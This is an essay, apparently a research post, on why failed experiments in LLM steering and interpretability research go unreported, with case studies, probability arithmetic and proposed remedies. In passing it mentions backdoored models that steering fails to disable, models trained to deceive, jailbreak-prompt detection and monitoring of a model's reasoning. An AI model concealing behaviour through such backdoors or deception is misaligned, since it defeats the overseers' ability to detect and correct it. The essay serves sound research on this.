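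Rosenthal also proposed a way to calculate how many unseen null results (results that don't support the hypothesis) it would take to undermine a published conclusion. Steering researchers would find this hard to apply because they measure success in many different ways.

In machine learning, a negative result usually means that a method failed to beat existing ones. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) distinguish the failure of a new method from the discovery that an established method works less well than people thought. They argue that the second kind is easier to publish. A researcher whose new steering method fails will therefore find it harder to publish that result than one who shows that a well-known method fails.

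### What researchers have measured

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments funded by the US government, which found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. *The state of null results*, a Springer Nature report on a survey of 11,069 researchers from all disciplines, found that 68% of those who had obtained null results had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. People who care about null results were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the true figures may be lower.

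The most direct measurement of how rarely machine learning papers report negative results comes from research on programs that solve the equations of fluid flow. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

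McGreivy and Hakim also compared two groups of papers. In the first, 76 papers claimed that a machine learning method was faster or used less computation than a standard solver, and 80% of them said so in the abstract. The second was 60 papers on a method that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers. Only 8% of these compared speeds in the abstract, and 12% did so anywhere in the paper. Part of the gap exists because McGreivy and Hakim chose the first group for claiming an advantage. But the second group shows that researchers rarely mention a comparison when they expect their method to do worse.

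*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), a study of how models trained on biological data work internally, reports the outcomes of all 141 hypotheses tested. About 70 were clearly wrong and 30 were inconclusive. The other 40 looked at least somewhat promising, but fewer than 15 passed the strictest control. These counts are not an estimate of how often steering fails, but a paper describing only the hypotheses that passed would have left out about nine tenths of the work.

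Evidence about replication in AI safety is mostly anecdotal. *zroe1's shortform* reports difficulty replicating several well-received safety papers, including one whose good statistics depended on a very specific way of testing. The post doesn't name the papers, so readers can't check the claim or tell whether any involved steering. One reply asked whether zroe1 had contacted the original researchers about missing details, which can make a sound result look false.

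### Why failures stay private

Reviewers reward papers that report improvement. Conferences ask them to judge significance, novelty and soundness, but Karl and colleagues argue that improved performance has come to stand in for all three because it is so easy to measure. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) blames both researchers and reviewers for the shortage of negative results, but notes that it is hard to separate their shares of the blame, since researchers may hold back a failure because they expect a rejection. The standard for success can be high. The Gemini steering team gave up on a vector that still worked because it no longer beat prompting.

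Admitting a failure can also be unpleasant. In a comment on the post co-written with Kurzeja, Turner recalled resisting the first negative results from Gemini and realising that losing a bet was the most painful part. Turner found the rest easier after conceding that Greenblatt had been right.

A steering experiment may also fail only because the experimenter tuned the method badly. One good combination of layer and strength shows that steering can work, but to show convincingly that it fails, a researcher has to search many combinations. In the 36-model study, function vectors did much better once the experimenters searched more settings. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a vector that worked on the Poser scenarios after an earlier one had failed. A researcher who has tried only the default settings has good reason to hesitate before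 publishing a failure.

A weak baseline can make a failed method look successful. McGreivy and Hakim consider a comparison between solvers fair only if it is made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against an efficient standard method. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 60 broke at least one of these rules. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard solver did better in seven. In steering, Cao and colleagues tested their vectors mainly against other steering vectors, and those tests could not show whether prompting would have done better. The Gemini team would probably have reported a success if it had stopped after the first version of the model, where many-shot prompting was unusually weak.

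Companies have a further reason not to report failures. They can end a project as soon as it stops looking useful, and writing up the failure takes time that their researchers could spend on the next project. Outsiders know about the Gemini project because two of its researchers wrote about it afterwards, but outsiders can't tell how many similar projects ended without a report.

Researchers share many failures, but often in places where others won't find them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists blog posts, social media threads, chat servers and private messages, some of which may later disappear. For example, a search of only conference proceedings would miss *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post about whether a model detects when an experimenter adds a concept's vector to its activations. Its author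 tried many strengths and several layers and found no case that met the strict definition of detection.

### How repeated tries create a success

Steering researchers have many choices to make, including the model, the behaviour, the examples, the layer and the strength. Each choice gives them another chance of a good result. If a method succeeds in a share p of model–task pairs, and a researcher tries n pairs, the chance of at least one success is

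1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

assuming that success on one pair doesn't affect the chance of success on another. Suppose p is 20%, the share of pairs in the 36-model study in which function vectors nearly matched five worked examples at default settings. The chance that all three of a researcher's tries fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so at least one succeeds 49% of the time. With ten tries, the chance of at least one success is 89%.

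Now suppose that 100 teams each try three pairs. About 60 of the 300 attempts succeed. About 49 teams have at least one success and publish, and the other 51 publish nothing. If the 49 teams describe only their successes, the method appears to work every time. If they report all three of their attempts, readers see about 60 successes in 147 attempts, or 41%. That is still twice the true rate, because the teams with no successes are missing from the count. Fuller reporting within each paper therefore solves only part of the problem.

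Real attempts are not independent, because closely related models tend to succeed or fail together. Three tries on three versions of Llama are therefore less likely to include a success than the formula suggests. But a success in one of them is weaker evidence of how the method would perform in a different model family.

Picking the best of several tries can also exaggerate the size of an effect. Suppose that ten steering strengths all give a true accuracy of 75%, and the experimenter tests each on 256 questions, the number the Gemini team had for validation. Chance typically moves each measured score by 2.7 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about four points too high on average. The inflation is usually smaller because experimenters tend to test every strength on the same questions, so the errors are partly shared. They can remove it by testing the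 chosen strength once more on new questions.

### Google DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case of published failures changing a research programme. Many researchers had hoped to use sparse autoencoder features to both understand and steer models. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had invested heavily in the method, wanted to know whether the features let them do anything useful that they could not already do. In 2025, they reported that the features did worse than a much simpler method on a practical task.

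The researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. They expected an advantage because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns in the training data than one that uses the whole activation. They ran the test at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 4,000 training prompts and 3,850 prompts from the new distribution.

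The ordinary linear classifier was almost perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. A classifier that used one sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders had seen too little conversation in training, but training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

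They then trained an ordinary classifier on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the task required.

The features did help the team find a fault in its data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a classifier could have told them apart by formatting instead of meaning. Smith and colleagues removed this difference before the main comparison. They acknowledge that removing it slightly favoured the ordinary classifier, which might otherwise have learned the formatting.

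After this project, the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority and turned to other topics, such as models deliberately trained to deceive and the differences between related models. Smith and colleagues say their own results would not have justified the change on their own. They also relied on negative results that other groups had published, including the poor steering scores in AxBench. If those groups had not published, the team might well have continued.

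Smith and colleagues still recommended sparse autoencoders for exploring unexplained behaviour, and thought that further work should concentrate on the method's basic limitations. They published this work as a forum post because they decided it was not a good fit for a paper. An earlier update from Google DeepMind had also shared replications and negative results that did not meet the team's standard for a paper.

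Citing the growing number of negative results, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations, so this result casts doubt on that measure as well as on the autoencoders.

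Published failures can also lead to improvements. After AxBench reported that steering with sparse autoencoder features worked poorly, researchers found better ways to choose the features.

### What else publication changes

Publishing a failure can keep other people from repeating it. In the Springer Nature survey, 22% of researchers said they had changed planned work to avoid duplicating a null result, and 11% said they had cancelled work for that reason. These answers rely on memory and cover all sciences, but nothing suggests that steering researchers would behave differently. A report that a steering vector did nothing at any layer of one model can also spare other researchers that search, so they can start with different examples.

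Publishing failures also makes estimates of success more accurate. *Steering off Course* describes a "generalization blind spot" in the steering literature, because most earlier papers had tested only a few selected models. The original DoLa results covered only the first Llama family, where the method helps. Readers could not know how unusual that family was until someone tested nine other models. Repeating the original experiment also exposed the scoring error.

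Researchers developing theories of steering need failures to explain. Braun studied why steering fails, starting with inputs and datasets on which earlier researchers had reported failures. If Tan and colleagues had published only average effects, later researchers would have had no pattern of anti-steerable inputs to investigate.

A larger study can also overturn an earlier finding before anyone builds a theory on it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models, making 4,032 comparisons in which a vector made with one prompt template was used with another. An earlier report had found a negative correlation between the similarity of two vectors and how well this transfer worked. In the larger study, the correlation almost disappeared, with values between −0.20 and 0.13.

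The same study reports that its main prediction failed. The experimenters expected to find cases where the logit lens could read the right answer from the activations but the vector could not make the model give it. This happened in only 3 of 72 combinations of task and model. The reverse was more common, and some vectors worked even though the logit lens could not find the right answer at any layer. A developer who used the logit lens to check whether a function vector was working could therefore wrongly conclude that it was not.

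Publishing failed experiments matters most when other people's safety depends on the method. Lan and colleagues argue that hospitals, regulators and others outside the field can't use interpretability findings with confidence unless someone has checked them. Suppose a company plans to remove hidden behaviours from its models by steering. Because researchers reported that steering switched off backdoors no better than random directions did, the company can choose another safeguard before it releases a model. Without that report, it might have discovered the weakness only after release.

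### Why more published failures may not help

Failed experiments may go unreported less often in steering than in other fields, because critical papers now appear at leading conferences. *Steering off Course* appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) presented *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with a largely negative answer, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) the same year. At ICML in 2026, Liu and Sreedhar presented *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*. They reported that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an ordinary chat model did not work cleanly in a related model trained to reason.

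These papers show that reviewers will accept a careful criticism of a well-known method. They are much weaker evidence that reviewers would accept a report on a new method that researchers tried and abandoned, since it has no reputation to challenge. Critical papers may also be more interesting now because so many positive ones came first.

Preliminary reports can also be too optimistic. Kantamneni and Engels first described their early work on sparse autoencoders in a forum post. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they call the results of the finished paper "substantially more negative". Although they had shared their early work openly, someone who read only the first post would have come away with too favourable an impression.

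Reports of failed experiments that were badly run can mislead as much as selectively reported successes. Lee divides failures into sound experiments that find no effect, experiments with faulty methods, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two occurred. A sound experiment that finds no effect is nearly always informative, but a faulty one is worth publishing only if others are likely to make the same mistake. Lee warns that publishing many careless reports could be worse than leaving failures unreported, as happens now.

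This risk grows as experiments become easier to run. Claude ran the small Gemma experiment in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* for its author, and dozens of similar tests would be easy to produce, but their results would be hard to interpret. Lee replies that language models also make it practical to search a large record of failures, which took human readers too long. Lee proposes experiments to test whether such a record would improve a model's predictions, but has not yet run them.

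More failed attempts give stronger evidence that a method never works. Three are weak evidence, because a method that works in half of all cases will fail three times in a row one time in eight. The experimenter should also first reproduce a case where the method did work. *Steering off Course* did this with DoLa on the original Llama, so DoLa's failure in other models can't simply be a fault in the software.

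A useful negative result also comes from testing a reasonable range of layers and strengths, on enough inputs to rule out an effect large enough to matter. The conclusion should apply only to the conditions tested. Liu and Sreedhar state these limits in their title. They use "static" and "unit-scale" to mean that they added one fixed vector at a strength of 1, so another strength might have worked.

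### Remedies and the evidence for them

The strongest evidence supports registered reports. Researchers submit their question and methods before they have any results, and a journal that accepts the plan must publish the paper whatever they find. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. Some of the difference may arise because researchers prefer this format for claims they doubt. Even so, a gap of 52 points is hard to explain without some selection in the ordinary papers.

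Researchers would also get reviewers' advice before spending money on computation, an advantage that *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* proposes a similar system in which reviewers judge a paper without seeing its results, but concedes that good reviewers are scarce.

Preregistration is a weaker version, in which researchers publish their plan without a journal's promise to publish the results. Karl and colleagues report that it has not caught on in machine learning, despite a workshop devoted to it, and suggest that this is because the field moves too fast and researchers want to stay flexible. Steering researchers could keep much of that flexibility by searching freely for layers and strengths on some models, then registering the method, the baselines and the remaining models before the final test.

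Workshops offer a place to publish work that the main conferences may reject. Karl and colleagues mention two for negative results, one of them called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", and a specialised online journal that has seen little recent activity. *Call for Papers* (2026), from the interpretability workshop BlackboxNLP, invites short papers that repeat established results. It asks for random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on new models and datasets. Nobody seems to have measured whether such workshops bring out failures that would otherwise have stayed private. They may also have trouble reaching authors, since only 15% of researchers in the Springer Nature survey knew of a journal that encouraged null results.

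Shared benchmarks make it harder to choose a flattering dataset or baseline. AxBench showed how far most steering methods were behind prompting, and FLAS's apparent lead over prompting disappeared in SteerScope. These results are good evidence that benchmarks expose weak claims. But benchmarks don't reveal unpublished attempts, and a team can still test 20 versions of its method on AxBench and report only the best.

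The simplest remedy is for researchers to report every model, behaviour and setting they tried, including the ones they dropped. This takes little extra work because they already have the results, and readers can then calculate a success rate. The results of the 51 teams in the example that published nothing would still be missing, so someone also has to repeat published experiments on models that the original team did not choose.

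Second Look Research, a group that repeats AI safety experiments, ran a fellowship for this work in the summer of 2026. The group says few people do it because it seldom leads to a full publication. The fellows found that published code was often incomplete or used different settings from the paper, and that writing up a replication could take longer than the engineering. Some replications strengthened the original finding. For example, Google's experiments on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning gave similar results on the newer GPT-5.5. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the group proposes to run its replicated experiments on new models as they come out, at a cost of up to about $5,000 per paper.

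Lan and colleagues propose a shared website that would keep a permanent record of replications, failures and unfinished experiments. Researchers could attach this work to the claims it affects and get credit for small contributions. If an assumption proved false, the site would warn people who followed any claim that depended on it. To show the need for this, they cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network, until a third study showed that both were partly right. The site would need many users to work, and Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited them.
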